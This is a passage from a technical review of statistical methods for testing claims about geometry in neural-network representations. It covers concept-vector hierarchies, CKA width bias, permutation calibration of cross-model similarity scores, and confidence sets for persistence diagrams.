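Only the real parents with 70% of the words give a result different from that of random vectors. With shuffled vectors, about 30% of the child's sampled words are missing from the parent's sample, so the child's vector extends only 70% as far in the parent's direction as the parent's own vector does. This makes the cosine negative. The vectors of real words in a category have something in common, so leaving out a word has little effect. For a parent with 100 words, an average cosine of 0.1 between the words' vectors would be enough to raise the 70% to about 97%.

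This baseline therefore supports the claim that words in a WordNet category share a direction, and a separate test supports it more directly. The researchers fitted each concept vector to 70% of its words and measured how far the other 30% lay along it, on a scale where 1 means full membership. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the vectors were shuffled, the held-out words also scored close to 0. Nonsense categories can't pass this test, because the vectors for "toaster" and "penguin" don't help predict the vector for the next random word. An untrained network can't pass it either, except by chance, because random weights don't make animal words resemble each other. The results therefore show that the shared directions are in the data and come from training.

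The baselines give less support to the finding of right angles between levels of a hierarchy. Consider an artificial parent, "bird or vehicle", made from two unrelated categories of similar size whose average vectors b and v are orthogonal and equally long. The parent's vector is (b + v)/2, and the difference between the child "bird" and the parent is (b − v)/2. Their dot product is (|b|² − |v|²)/4, which is zero. This meaningless parent therefore passes the test for right angles, even with held-out words, because each half is a coherent category. Version 2 has no such control, so the right angles it reports can't be used to distinguish a natural hierarchy from an arbitrary union of categories.

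Similarity between siblings is better evidence for a hierarchy than the right angles are, because it can distinguish the real vectors from shuffled ones. The theory predicts a clearly positive cosine between mammal and bird, and Park and colleagues found that cosines across the noun hierarchy did follow distance in WordNet. After shuffling, parents and children remained similar because they share words, but siblings became almost orthogonal. "Bird" and "vehicle" would presumably have a low cosine even with the real vectors.

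Every set of categories forms a simplex, so the shape alone is not evidence of genuine structure, whatever baseline it is compared with. The simplex's size may carry some information. A reader who repeated the critics' test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary also got simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. That would follow if animal words share a direction and random tokens don't.

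### Other coordinates, other texts

Everything above depends on whitening. Park and colleagues found that with centred but unwhitened unembeddings, the parent and the difference between child and parent were no longer orthogonal. But the choice of coordinates isn't arbitrary. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite each vector as a sum of a few learned directions) trained on unembeddings found meaningful directions only after whitening.

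The method is also limited to the final layer and, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes, to single-token concepts, which excludes a relation such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. That paper instead maps a child concept's representation at an earlier layer to its parent's at a later one.

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applied Park's estimator to activations for texts about mathematical concepts, in two versions of the language model R1-Qwen. The right angles between levels found in token vectors did not appear in these activations. Across 120 pairs of a concept and a more general one (its parent), the cosine that should have been zero was between −0.67 and −0.68. It was −0.70 when an unrelated concept took the parent's place. By the formula above, the vectors of a concept and its parent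 had a cosine of only about 0.1, so they were almost as unrelated as those of two random concepts. Ratios computed from the same vectors predicted which concepts contain which others about as accurately as chance.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the hierarchy that does appear in word vectors. It uses counts of which words occur near each other to predict that the leading principal components of word embeddings will separate broad branches of WordNet, and later components finer ones. This pattern appears in Word2Vec and extends to large language models, and it doesn't require concept vectors to be exactly orthogonal. The hierarchy, much like the circle of months, is then a real product of training that word-pair counts may largely explain.

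## Similarity scores that rise with width and depth

Claims about circles and simplices concern a single point cloud. Researchers also compare point clouds from different networks, and the similarity score they use can mislead them even if neither cloud is flawed.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the boldest claim of this kind in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging on one representation of the world, and that larger networks converge further. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and sentences are shadows of the same reality, which good enough models of either should recover.

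Part of their evidence came from 78 vision models. For each of 1,000 photographs of places, they found the ten other photographs nearest to it in each model's activations. Models that did well on 19 visual tasks shared more of these neighbours with one another than weak models did. This is suggestive at best, because the strong models were probably alike in other ways too. The 78 included 17 vision transformers of various sizes and 49 small networks of a single older design, many of them trained on synthetic images.

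Huh and colleagues found more striking evidence when they compared vision models with language models. They gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to the vision models and the images' captions to the language models, then compared the neighbours again. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours for a caption matched a vision model's neighbours for the image. The highest score was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether that is a lot or a little.

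They also offer a theory. In an idealized world where every event has exactly one image and one description, certain learning methods arrive at a similarity between two things that depends only on how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Those co-occurrence statistics are the same for images and text, so the representations are too. Word-pair counts made the month circle seem less significant, but in this theory co-occurrence is the proposed mechanism for convergence, so the dispute is about whether the scores show convergence at all.

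### CKA and neighbour overlap

Suppose two networks process the same n inputs. Their activations form two tables, X with d_x columns and Y with d_y columns, and row i of each belongs to the same input (or to an image and its caption). The columns of X don't correspond to those of Y, so a similarity score has to compare how the inputs relate to each other in each table.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products. For each network, subtract the column means and write the dot product of every input with every input, itself included, in an n × n table. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as two long lists of numbers. An equivalent formula is

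CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. It stays the same if one cloud rotates or grows evenly, but changes if the cloud stretches in some directions more than in others.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses less information. It finds each input's k nearest neighbours in each network and computes the fraction of the k that the two networks share. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs. It depends only on which inputs are the k nearest neighbours, not on how far away they are.

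Huh and colleagues chose neighbour overlap for their main results because they had found only a "very weak trend" with CKA, even between models of the same kind. They argued that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. CKA is still one of the most common scores in the field.

### Why unrelated clouds look similar

CKA gives a high score to wide networks that have nothing in common, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed. Suppose that X and Y are independent and that each has uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero and variance one. Dividing XᵀY by n − 1 gives the cross-covariance, a table of d_x · d_y sample covariances between unrelated coordinates. Each of these averages zero, but its square averages 1/(n − 1), and squares can't cancel. The expected sum of squares, which Gröger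 and colleagues call the interaction energy, is therefore

d_x · d_y / (n − 1)

To turn this into a CKA score, take Gaussian data with d_x = d_y = d and write r for d/n. The numerator is then about d²/n, or d·r. In the denominator, the covariance matrix of X has d diagonal entries close to 1, which contribute d to its sum of squares. It also has about d² off-diagonal entries whose squares average 1/n, which contribute another d·r. The same goes for Y, so the denominator is about d(1 + r), and

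CKA ≈ d·r / (d(1 + r)) = r / (1 + r)

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks would score 0.5 at width 1,024, 0.8 at width 4,096, and 0.89 at width 8,192, where d/n is 8.

When there are far more dimensions than points, random points are almost at right angles to each other, as the random concept vectors were. Each dot-product table is then close to zero everywhere except along its diagonal, where the numbers are equal, so any two such tables match.

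Related representations get inflated scores too. In the construction that Gröger and colleagues analyse, two representations that share half their variance have a true CKA of 0.25, but the estimate rises towards 1 as the width grows with the number of inputs fixed.

Real activations have most of their variance in a few directions, so their effective d is smaller than the layer's width, and their chance level is lower than the formula gives for that width. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) measured this chance level for ten language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using 200 text fragments. The average CKA after random re-pairing was 0.316, which by the formula corresponds to about 90 effective dimensions, although the layers have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The raw CKA between these models rose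 from 0.35 to 0.73 with scale, which could easily be mistaken for convergence.

For neighbour overlap, the chance level doesn't depend on width. If the two networks are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one has a k/(n − 1) probability of being among its k neighbours in the other, so this is also the expected score. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, it is just under 0.01. Huh and colleagues reported 0.16, about sixteen times as high.

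### The best of many layer pairs

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model. Huh and colleagues therefore compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and reported the highest score, as is common. For models with 24 and 32 layers, this means comparing 768 pairs.

This is a case of multiple comparisons, where searching more possibilities produces more chance findings, as with the choice among ten planes for the weekday ring. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, the highest of four would typically be about one standard deviation above the mean, the highest of 768 about three, and the highest of 16,384 (two models with 128 layers each) about four. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real number of independent chances is smaller, but it still tends to grow with depth.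 Gröger and colleagues prove that, even if the scores are correlated, the expected maximum exceeds the mean by at most a constant times σ√(log M), where M is the number of pairs and σ measures the spread of their scores.

The two effects compound because deeper models also tend to be wider. The best CKA score can therefore rise with model size even when the models are no more similar.

### Calibration against shuffled pairs

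Gröger and colleagues correct both effects with a permutation test. For an image model and a language model it works as follows:

1. Score every pair of layers with the true captions and record the maximum, T.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each image now goes with an arbitrary one. Use the same shuffle in every layer of the language model.
3. Score every pair of layers again and record the new maximum.
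4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 between 200 and 500 times.
5. Put T and all the shuffled maxima in order and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Compute the calibrated score, (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

The p-value is calculated from the same shuffles, with one added to both the numerator and the denominator. Rescaling changes a raw CKA of 0.91 to 0.18 if τ is 0.89, but to 0.82 if τ is 0.5, and leaves a perfect similarity of 1 unchanged.

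The shuffle has to be the same in every layer because the null hypothesis is that the pairing of images with captions is meaningless. Under that hypothesis, a caption's activations from all layers of the language model could, as a set, equally well belong to any image. Shuffling each layer separately would break up these sets by pairing an image with layer 20's activations for one caption and layer 21's for another, which the null hypothesis doesn't allow. It would also make the scores of neighbouring layers nearly independent, so the maximum across layers would tend to be higher and the threshold would usually be too strict.

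The null also has to repeat the search for the best layer pair. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest calibrated score is not enough. With 768 unrelated pairs and a 5% threshold, about 38 would pass by chance on average, and the maximum would come from one of them. In simulations with 2 to 128 layers of pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found that scores calibrated this way still rose with depth, while scores from the full procedure did not. The principle goes back to maxT, a 1993 method for multiple testing.

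### The re-test on 204 model pairs

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original comparison with the same 1,024 image-text pairs. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, giving 204 model pairs with d/n from 0.19 to 8. They calculated how each similarity score correlated with the language models' capability, before and after calibrating the score.

| Score | Correlation before | Correlation after |
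|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation; 48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration mostly removes the trend in CKA, and with it the evidence that CKA similarity grows with capability, but the trend in neighbour overlap remains. All 204 pairs are still significantly similar at the 5% level by both scores, most with p-values of about 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles can give.

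Gröger and colleagues say calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase with model size. That seems too strong for a correlation of 0.45, though with only 12 language models, neither 0.45 nor 0.86 is as precise as 204 pairs would suggest. The result for unbiased CKA is also puzzling, because this version leaves out the diagonal of the dot-product tables and so its chance level is already near zero at any width. Width bias therefore can't explain its correlation of 0.65 before calibration, and the search over layers would have to account for the drop after calibration.

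They derive an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis from this contrast, which is that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because two point clouds with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but clouds with the same neighbourhoods can differ in overall geometry. They found the same pattern when comparing video models with language models, although only the larger video models showed the trend in neighbourhood overlap.

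They add that models match in which points are neighbours but not in how close those neighbours are. Their evidence comes from CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel, which counts only points extremely close together. The raw scores were near 1 and the calibrated scores near zero. This may only mean that the kernel was too narrow to include any neighbours, in which case both tables would again be near zero off the diagonal. With wider kernels, the agreement was significant.

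Gröger and colleagues state two limits. First, the shuffles assume exchangeability, meaning that under the null hypothesis any caption could go with any image. If the images come in groups, such as several photographs of one building, the shuffles must preserve those groups for the test to be valid. Second, similarity has no true scale, so a calibrated score of 0.15 is evidence of agreement beyond chance but can't be called strong or weak in absolute terms.

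### Newer models, cleaner captions

The calibration does little to weaken the main evidence of Huh and colleagues, who relied on neighbour overlap from the start. Gröger and colleagues present their result as refining the hypothesis, not refuting it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) goes further and calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though it still examines how depth, width and modality bias the scores. That description fits the evidence that some similarity exists, but it fits less well the claim that similarity keeps growing as models improve.

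*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) raises a different objection to that claim, reporting that the trend doesn't extend to recent language models. It also reports that overlap falls as the dataset grows if k stays fixed. Part of that drop comes from the lower chance level, but the task also gets harder. Among a thousand images, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog may be other dogs, while among millions they may be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, details that captions seldom mention. Huh and colleagues had expected such missing information to cap the similarity and left open whether the cap would matter in practice. *Back into Plato's Cave* concludes that it does, because richer captions help but the gains level off well below the agreement between models of the same kind.

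The most recent results partly restore the trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3. On the original Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy, the correlation between overlap and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 0.46. On long captions written by people it was 0.66, both before and after calibration, and it was still 0.59 when a language model had cut those captions to a tenth of their length. They conclude that clean captions matter more than long ones. With only 21 models, however, the gap between 0.46 and 0.66 could easily be due to chance. On another dataset, which has short synthetic captions, the correlation was only 0.26 and not significant. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, didn't correlate with overlap, although Huh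 and colleagues had found a correlation in older models.

Herbst and colleagues also provide the best available comparisons for judging whether 0.16 is a large overlap. On the Wikipedia data, the best layers of DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B reached an overlap of 0.143, while two vision models reached 0.538 and two language models about 0.5. On the long captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3. CLIP, which was trained specifically to match images with captions, scored 0.292, and a newer model of that type scored 0.445. The agreement between image and text models is therefore substantial compared with that of models trained to match the two, but far from a single shared representation.

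### A shuffled baseline that is too weak

Shuffling can also destroy too much structure, as it does with smooth curves. Picozzi gives an example with both a weak and a strong null model.

A small push to a language model's final activation slightly changes the probability of every possible next word. For each model, Picozzi found the six directions in which a push changes the output most and wrote each one as a list of changes in word probabilities. The six lists span a six-dimensional subspace. Between models from different families, these subspaces had an average overlap of 0.698, where 1 means identical. Shuffling the words reduced the overlap to 0.025. By that baseline, 96% of the overlap would be shared structure.

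But a small push moves likely words much more than unlikely ones. Two competent models mostly agree about which words are likely, so their lists have large entries in the same places, whatever their internal geometry. Shuffling the words destroys this agreement too. Picozzi therefore built a magnitude-matched null, which keeps the size of each word's change and randomizes only its direction. The overlap under this null was 0.636, which leaves an excess of 0.063 (95% interval 0.056 to 0.070), or about 9% of the original overlap.

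The chance level is this high because the large changes fall on so few words that the subspaces have little room to differ. On the usual definition, two random six-dimensional subspaces of an m-dimensional space have an average overlap of 6/m. An overlap of 0.025 therefore corresponds to 240 dimensions, and 0.636 to between nine and ten.

The remaining 9% of the agreement appears to be real. It is concentrated in the directions that most affect the output, and it is larger between models from the same family (0.088) than between models from different families (0.064). The other 91% is also real, but it follows from the models' similar predictions, so it isn't evidence of further shared structure.

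The scores for images and captions could have a similar weakness. Any decent vision model may place photographs of churches near each other, and any decent language model may do the same with captions about churches. Shuffling captions across all topics destroys this coarse agreement along with any finer agreement. Shuffling them only within a topic would test whether the two models also represent the same churches as similar.

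## Confidence sets for persistence diagrams

A test for a loop or a hole in a point cloud has to measure how much of the cloud's shape could come from having a limited number of points. A label shuffle can't test for these features.

A finite set of points has no holes, only gaps between the points. Persistent homology therefore grows a ball around each point and records how the union of the balls changes as the radius increases. At first every ball is a separate component. Then components merge, chains of overlapping balls close into loops, and finally the loops fill in. In three or more dimensions the balls can also enclose a void, like the inside of a football. Each feature appears at one radius and disappears at another, and the difference between the two radii is its lifetime.

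*Confidence Sets for Persistence Diagrams* (Fasy, Lecci and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with 30 random points from a circle of radius 2. Balls of radius 0.5 around the points form two components and no loop. At radius 0.8 the components join and a loop closes. At radius 2 the balls reach the centre of the circle and the loop disappears, so its lifetime is 1.2.

A persistence diagram plots each feature as a dot, with the radius at which the feature appears on the horizontal axis and the radius at which it disappears on the vertical axis. The loop in the example is the dot (0.8, 2). All dots lie above the diagonal, and a dot's height above it is the feature's lifetime. Researchers usually interpret dots far above the diagonal as structure and dots near it as noise, but this convention doesn't specify a threshold between the two.

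Software replaces the balls with a network of points, edges and triangles. The Čech complex fills in a triangle when the balls around its three corners share a common point, which reproduces the union of balls exactly. The Vietoris–Rips complex fills it in when the three corners are within a given distance of one another. This takes less computation and needs only a table of pairwise distances, but it changes the scale. The loop of a densely sampled unit circle disappears at a pairwise distance of √3, or about 1.73, instead of at a ball radius of 1.

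### The stability theorem

The circle itself also has a persistence diagram, built by thickening the curve just as one grows balls around points. Its loop is there from the start and disappears at 2, so its dot is (0, 2). The sample's dot, (0.8, 2), is an estimate of the circle's dot.

The bottleneck distance measures how far apart two diagrams are. It pairs each dot either with a dot in the other diagram or with the nearest point on the diagonal, which amounts to dismissing it as noise. A move costs the larger of its horizontal and vertical changes, and a pairing costs as much as its most expensive move. The bottleneck distance is the cost of the cheapest pairing:

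W(D₁, D₂) = min over pairings g of [max over dots z of ‖z − g(z)‖∞]

Matching the two loops in the example to each other gives a distance of 0.8. Matching both to the diagonal instead would give 1, because (0, 2) is that far from (1, 1). The bottleneck distance between the loops is the smaller value, 0.8.

The Hausdorff distance H compares the sets of points themselves. It is the largest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. All 30 sample points lie on the circle, so H is the distance from the middle of the widest gap, measured along the circle, to the nearest sample point. The loop closed at a ball radius of 0.8, so that gap is 1.6 wide, or about 47 degrees of arc, and H is 0.82.

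The stability theorem connects the two distances:

W(diagram of the sample, diagram of the shape) ≤ H(sample, shape)

In the example, 0.80 is indeed less than 0.82. The theorem lets statisticians address a question about topology by estimating how well the points cover the shape, which they can do without knowing what the shape is.

A widest gap of 47 degrees is typical for 30 random points on a circle, although evenly spaced points would be only 12 degrees apart. The widest gap between n random points averages (360/n)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) degrees, which is 48 for n = 30.

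### The subsampling method

A confidence set needs a number c that H(sample, shape) exceeds with a probability of at most α, usually 5%. Since nobody knows the shape, the subsampling method lets the full sample stand in for it:

1. Draw a random subsample of b of the n points.
2. Compute the Hausdorff distance between the subsample and the full sample.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times.
4. Find the value that only a fraction α of these distances exceed.
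5. Double it to get c.

The doubling accounts for the distance between the full sample and the true shape. A subsample's distance from the shape is at most its distance from the full sample plus the full sample's distance from the shape. When b is much smaller than n, the full sample is normally closer to the shape than the subsample is to the full sample, so the total is at most twice the subsample's distance from the full sample.

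Fasy and colleagues prove that if b grows more slowly than n/log n, the error probability is at most α plus a term of order (b/n)^(1/4). That term shrinks so slowly that (b/n)^(1/4) is still 0.56 when b is a tenth of n. The proof therefore guarantees little at realistic sample sizes, although the method may work much better than this bound suggests.

The confidence set consists of all diagrams within a bottleneck distance of c from the estimated one. In these diagrams, a dot can be up to c further right and c lower, which is enough to reach the diagonal if its lifetime is 2c or less. A feature therefore counts as signal only if its lifetime exceeds 2c. On the plot, dots within the band along the diagonal where lifetimes are 2c or less could be noise.

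The loop in the example has a lifetime of 1.2, so it counts as signal only if c is below 0.6. But the true diagram is 0.8 from the estimated one, so with these 30 points, any confidence set wide enough to contain the true diagram is too wide for the loop to count as signal. More generally, if the loop of a circle of radius r appears at radius β, the set contains the true diagram only if c ≥ β, and the loop counts as signal only if r − β > 2c. Both conditions can hold only if β is less than r/3, which usually takes about 40 random points.

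The method also tends to give wider bands than necessary. With 500 random points on a unit circle, every part of the circle is within 0.06 of a sample point in about 95% of samples, so a c of about 0.06 would be enough for a 95% confidence set. Subsamples of 250 would give a c of about 0.21, and subsamples of 80 would give about 0.58. With subsamples of 80, a loop would need a lifetime of 1.15 to count as significant, which is impossible on a unit circle. The subsample size b can therefore decide the result, and the theory only restricts how fast b may grow with n. Fasy and colleagues call the method "very conservative" and conjecture that its bias can be corrected.

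### Concentration, shells and density

The concentration method replaces subsampling with a formula. Let d be the dimension of the shape and ρ the density of points in its emptiest region (the probability of landing in a small ball there, divided by the ball's diameter to the power d). For small t,

P(H > t) ≤ (2^(d+1) / (ρt^d)) · exp(−nρt^d / 2)

The bound is derived by covering the shape with small balls, bounding the probability that each ball contains no sample points, and adding up these bounds. Setting the right-hand side to α and solving for t gives c. For 500 points on the unit circle, ρ is 1/(2π) and c is about 0.20, again more than three times as large as necessary.

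Researchers have to estimate ρ from the data, and a single sparse region makes ρ small, which widens the band everywhere. The method of shells reduces this problem by dividing the shape into regions of similar density and adding up a separate bound for each. It requires the density to vary smoothly across a range of values, which rules out the uniform distribution.

The density method smooths the points into an estimated density and follows the regions where the density exceeds a threshold, as the threshold falls. Lifetimes are therefore differences in density, not distances. The bootstrap finds c by repeatedly drawing n points from the sample with replacement, estimating the density again and recording the largest change anywhere. After many repetitions, c is the value that only a fraction α of these changes exceed. A cruder version uses a formula instead of resampling and usually gives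 a wider band.

Software evaluates the density on a grid, which makes the method unusable on raw activations. In 4,096 dimensions, a grid with only two positions per coordinate would have 2^4096 points. Researchers would first have to reduce the activations to a few dimensions.

### The experiments on circles and eyeglasses

Fasy and colleagues tried the methods on artificial data with 95% bands. The eyeglasses curve consists of two unit circles joined together.

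| Data | Subsampling | Concentration | Shells | Density bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 500 evenly distributed points | Found the loop | Found the loop | Not applicable | Found the loop |
| Circle, 1,000 points, one part sparse | Found the loop | Missed it | Found the loop | Missed it |
| Eyeglasses, 1,000 points, two loops | Found both | Found one | Not applicable | Found one |
| Circle and eyeglasses with outliers | Missed the loops | Missed the loops | Not applicable | Little affected by the outliers |

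The density formula without resampling missed the loop on both circles. Subsampling did best on clean data, although its bands are conservative, but it failed completely with a few outliers. Each row describes one or two samples, and the researchers present the experiments as a proof of concept. All the shapes have loops, so the experiments test how often the methods miss a loop but not how often they report one that isn't there.

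A single outlier at the centre of a unit circle shortens the loop's lifetime and makes the band much wider. The balls now meet halfway between the centre and the circle, so the loop disappears at 0.5 instead of 1. If b is at most half of n, at least half of the subsamples leave out the central point, and each of these is at a Hausdorff distance of 1 from the full sample. So c is at least 2, and a loop would need a lifetime of more than 4 to fall outside the band.

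Chazal, Fasy and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Topological Inference*, address this by replacing the distance to the nearest sample point with the distance to a measure, which uses the k nearest points:

δ(x)² = average of ‖X_i − x‖² over the k sample points nearest to x

Suppose there are 1,000 points on the circle, one at the centre, and k = 10. The outlier reduces the ordinary distance at the centre from 1 to 0, but it reduces δ only from 1 to √0.9, or about 0.95, so the loop survives almost unchanged. Chazal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a bootstrap gives valid bands for δ as n grows. They also propose a bottleneck bootstrap, which compares the diagrams of the resampled data directly with the original diagram. It gives narrower bands because it does not use the stability theorem's bound, which can be loose, but it needs stronger assumptions.

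### Activations and the assumptions

The guarantees for the distance-based methods assume that the points are independent draws, that they lie exactly on the shape without noise, and that they have at least some minimum density everywhere on it. They also assume that the shape is a compact manifold without boundary, meaning a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent that is finite in extent and has no ends or edges. Activations can violate every one of these assumptions.

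Tokens from the same document share a topic and a style, so ten thousand tokens from twenty documents contain much less information than ten thousand independent draws. Drawing whole documents in the subsampling step would reflect the uncertainty better, though the published proof doesn't cover it. Other point clouds aren't random samples. If researchers average the activations for each of the twelve months, their data include every month, so there is little sampling error for a confidence band to measure.

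The representation may also have a shape other than a continuous loop. The curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku has two ends, and the weekday activations in Llama-3.1-8B form seven separate clusters. Persistent homology would probably still report a loop for the weekdays. If seven tight clusters are spaced evenly around a unit circle, a loop appears when the balls around the points reach a radius of 0.43 and bridge the gaps, and it disappears at a radius of 1. A long-lived loop is therefore not evidence that the positions between the clusters mean anything. Collecting more points would help distinguish a continuous ring from clusters, because the radius at which the loop appears falls towards zero for a ring but stays near 0.43 for the clusters.

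The number of points needed depends heavily on the shape's intrinsic dimension d. The distance between the sample and the shape shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many points, which is twice as many for a curve, four times for a surface, and about 1,000 times when d = 10. Computing power then also becomes a limit. *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023) reports that the worst-case computation for finding loops grows as the sixth power of n, so 1,000 times as many points could take 10^18 times as much computation.

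### Noise in 4,096 dimensions

Outliers can fill in a loop, but noise in every coordinate hides it differently, as Damrich and colleagues show. Take two points a distance s apart in D dimensions and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of both. The noise is nearly at right angles to the line between them, so by Pythagoras the average squared distance becomes

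s² + 2σ²D

For a unit circle, s ranges from 0 to 2. With σ = 0.1 and D = 4,096, the noise term is 81.92, so typical distances range from √81.92 = 9.05 for neighbouring points to √85.92 = 9.27 for points on opposite sides. Noise of a tenth of the radius per coordinate makes all the distances almost equal. Each distance also fluctuates by about 0.1, nearly half the gap between 9.05 and 9.27.

In a Vietoris–Rips diagram, the loop's lifetime would fall from about 1.7 to about 0.16 even without those fluctuations, although no points have moved into the middle of the circle. The loop is still in the cloud's average shape, but it is barely detectable from pairwise distances.

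Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so this example is probably too pessimistic. If the same noise per coordinate filled only 90 dimensions, the distances would range from 1.34 to 2.41. Averaging 100 activations for each position on the circle would also help. It would reduce the noise to 0.01 per coordinate, and the distances between the averages would range from 0.91 to 2.20 even in 4,096 dimensions. But researchers can average only if they already know which activations belong together.

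Another remedy is to apply PCA first. Damrich and colleagues found that this works if the number of components matches the true dimension of the data, which researchers seldom know. Keeping too many components brought the noise back, and keeping too few removed the shape. Since PCA can also produce smooth curves from noise, any null data should go through the same reduction.

Their solution uses only the information about which points are neighbours. It connects every point to its k nearest neighbours, and a walker moves at random along these connections. The effective resistance between two points is based on the average number of steps the walker needs to get from one to the other and back, with a correction for large graphs. The diffusion distance compares where walkers from the two points are likely to be after a fixed number of steps. Both depend on many paths, so a single false connection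 across the circle has little effect on them, though it could completely change the shortest path between two points.

The researchers compared these spectral distances with ordinary distance and other alternatives on samples of 1,000 points. They scored each method by how much longer the real loop persisted than the next most persistent one. For a circle in 50 dimensions, the score with ordinary distance fell to zero at a noise of about 0.2 per coordinate. The distance to a measure failed at about 0.15, because it protects against a few bad points but not against equal noise in every point. The spectral distances performed very well at every noise level tested, up to 0.35. As a control, the researchers looked for loops on a sphere, which has none, and no method found any that persisted.

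The spectral distances did less well on a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), where effective resistance only matched ordinary distance and diffusion distance did poorly until there were more points. The spectral distances scored highest on six single-cell gene-activity datasets, which had 10 to 5,156 dimensions and cycles known from biology. The published scores use the best settings for each dataset, which researchers could not identify without knowing the answer, although the results for spectral distances varied little with the settings.

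The difficulty of recognizing neighbours depends mainly on σ²√D. By that measure, noise of σ = 0.1 in D = 4,096 dimensions is about as hard as σ = 0.30 in D = 50, so spectral distances should still find the circle. Damrich and colleagues suggest using these distances on neural network activations but did not test this. They also have no proof that the distances are robust, and their score is not a p-value. Researchers would have to run the same procedure on null data, such as covariance-matched Gaussian points, to get a p-value.

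### A p-value for each loop

A band has a single width for the whole diagram. *A universal null-distribution for topological data analysis* (Bobrowski and Skraba, 2023) instead proposes a separate p-value for each loop. It replaces the lifetime with the ratio π of the radius at which a loop disappears to the radius at which it appears. Rescaling the whole cloud doesn't change this ratio, and loops formed by a few distant outliers get less weight. In one of the paper's examples, a ring of outliers has a longer lifetime than a dense ring (2 versus 0.475) but a smaller ratio (2 versus 3.4).

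Their central claim is that, after a simple rescaling, the ratios of noise loops have the same distribution for almost any point cloud. In a Vietoris–Rips diagram, the resulting p-value simplifies to

p = π^(−κ), with κ = 0.56 / (geometric mean of log π over all loops in the diagram)

This method estimates the noise level from the diagram itself, assuming that nearly all its loops are noise. If the geometric mean is 0.1, a typical loop disappears at about 1.1 times the radius at which it appeared, and κ is 5.6. A loop with a ratio of 3 then has a p-value of 0.002, and one with a ratio of 4 has a p-value of 0.0004. If the diagram contains 100 loops, the Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons lowers the 5% threshold to 0.0005, so only the loop with a ratio of 4 is significant.

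The universal distribution is a conjecture supported by experiments. Bobrowski and Skraba tested points from many shapes and distributions, random walks, a chaotic system, image patches and speech. They also tested 384-dimensional embeddings of the sentences in a book, which are the closest of these to language-model activations. Statistical tests found no significant departure from the conjectured distribution in any of them. The fit is slightly worse in the tails, which the researchers attribute to slow convergence. The worse fit matters because small p-values come from the tail.

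The exceptions are point clouds with unusually even spacing, such as slightly disturbed grids. Average activations for consecutive character counts may well be spaced this evenly, so the formula could be unreliable for them.

The method can also detect a false loop in a ring with a gap. In *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams* (2022), an earlier version of the work, Bobrowski and Skraba cut a strip out of a ring-shaped region, which removed its hole, and drew 1,000 points from what remained. With a cut 0.25 wide, the false loop had a p-value of 0.16 and failed the test. With a cut of 0.15, the false loop in one sample passed with a p-value of 0.008, although they report that the test reliably rejects it at about that width. Any method would struggle to detect a cut narrow enough to look like an ordinary gap between points.

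Sample size also affects whether real loops are detected. Earlier research had reported five loops in a cloud of 3 × 3 patches from photographs. Bobrowski and Skraba almost always detected one of them, and detected more as they added patches. They detected the fifth only some of the time, because parts of it contain few points. A real loop may therefore go undetected only because the sample is too small.

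### Loops in untrained networks

All these methods test presence, the first of the four meanings of "genuine", so they can't show that training produced a loop. Photographs of an object turning through 360 degrees already form a loop in pixel space, and a network with random weights will usually map that loop to another one. With enough photographs and little noise, the loop would lie outside the band in both the trained and the untrained network.

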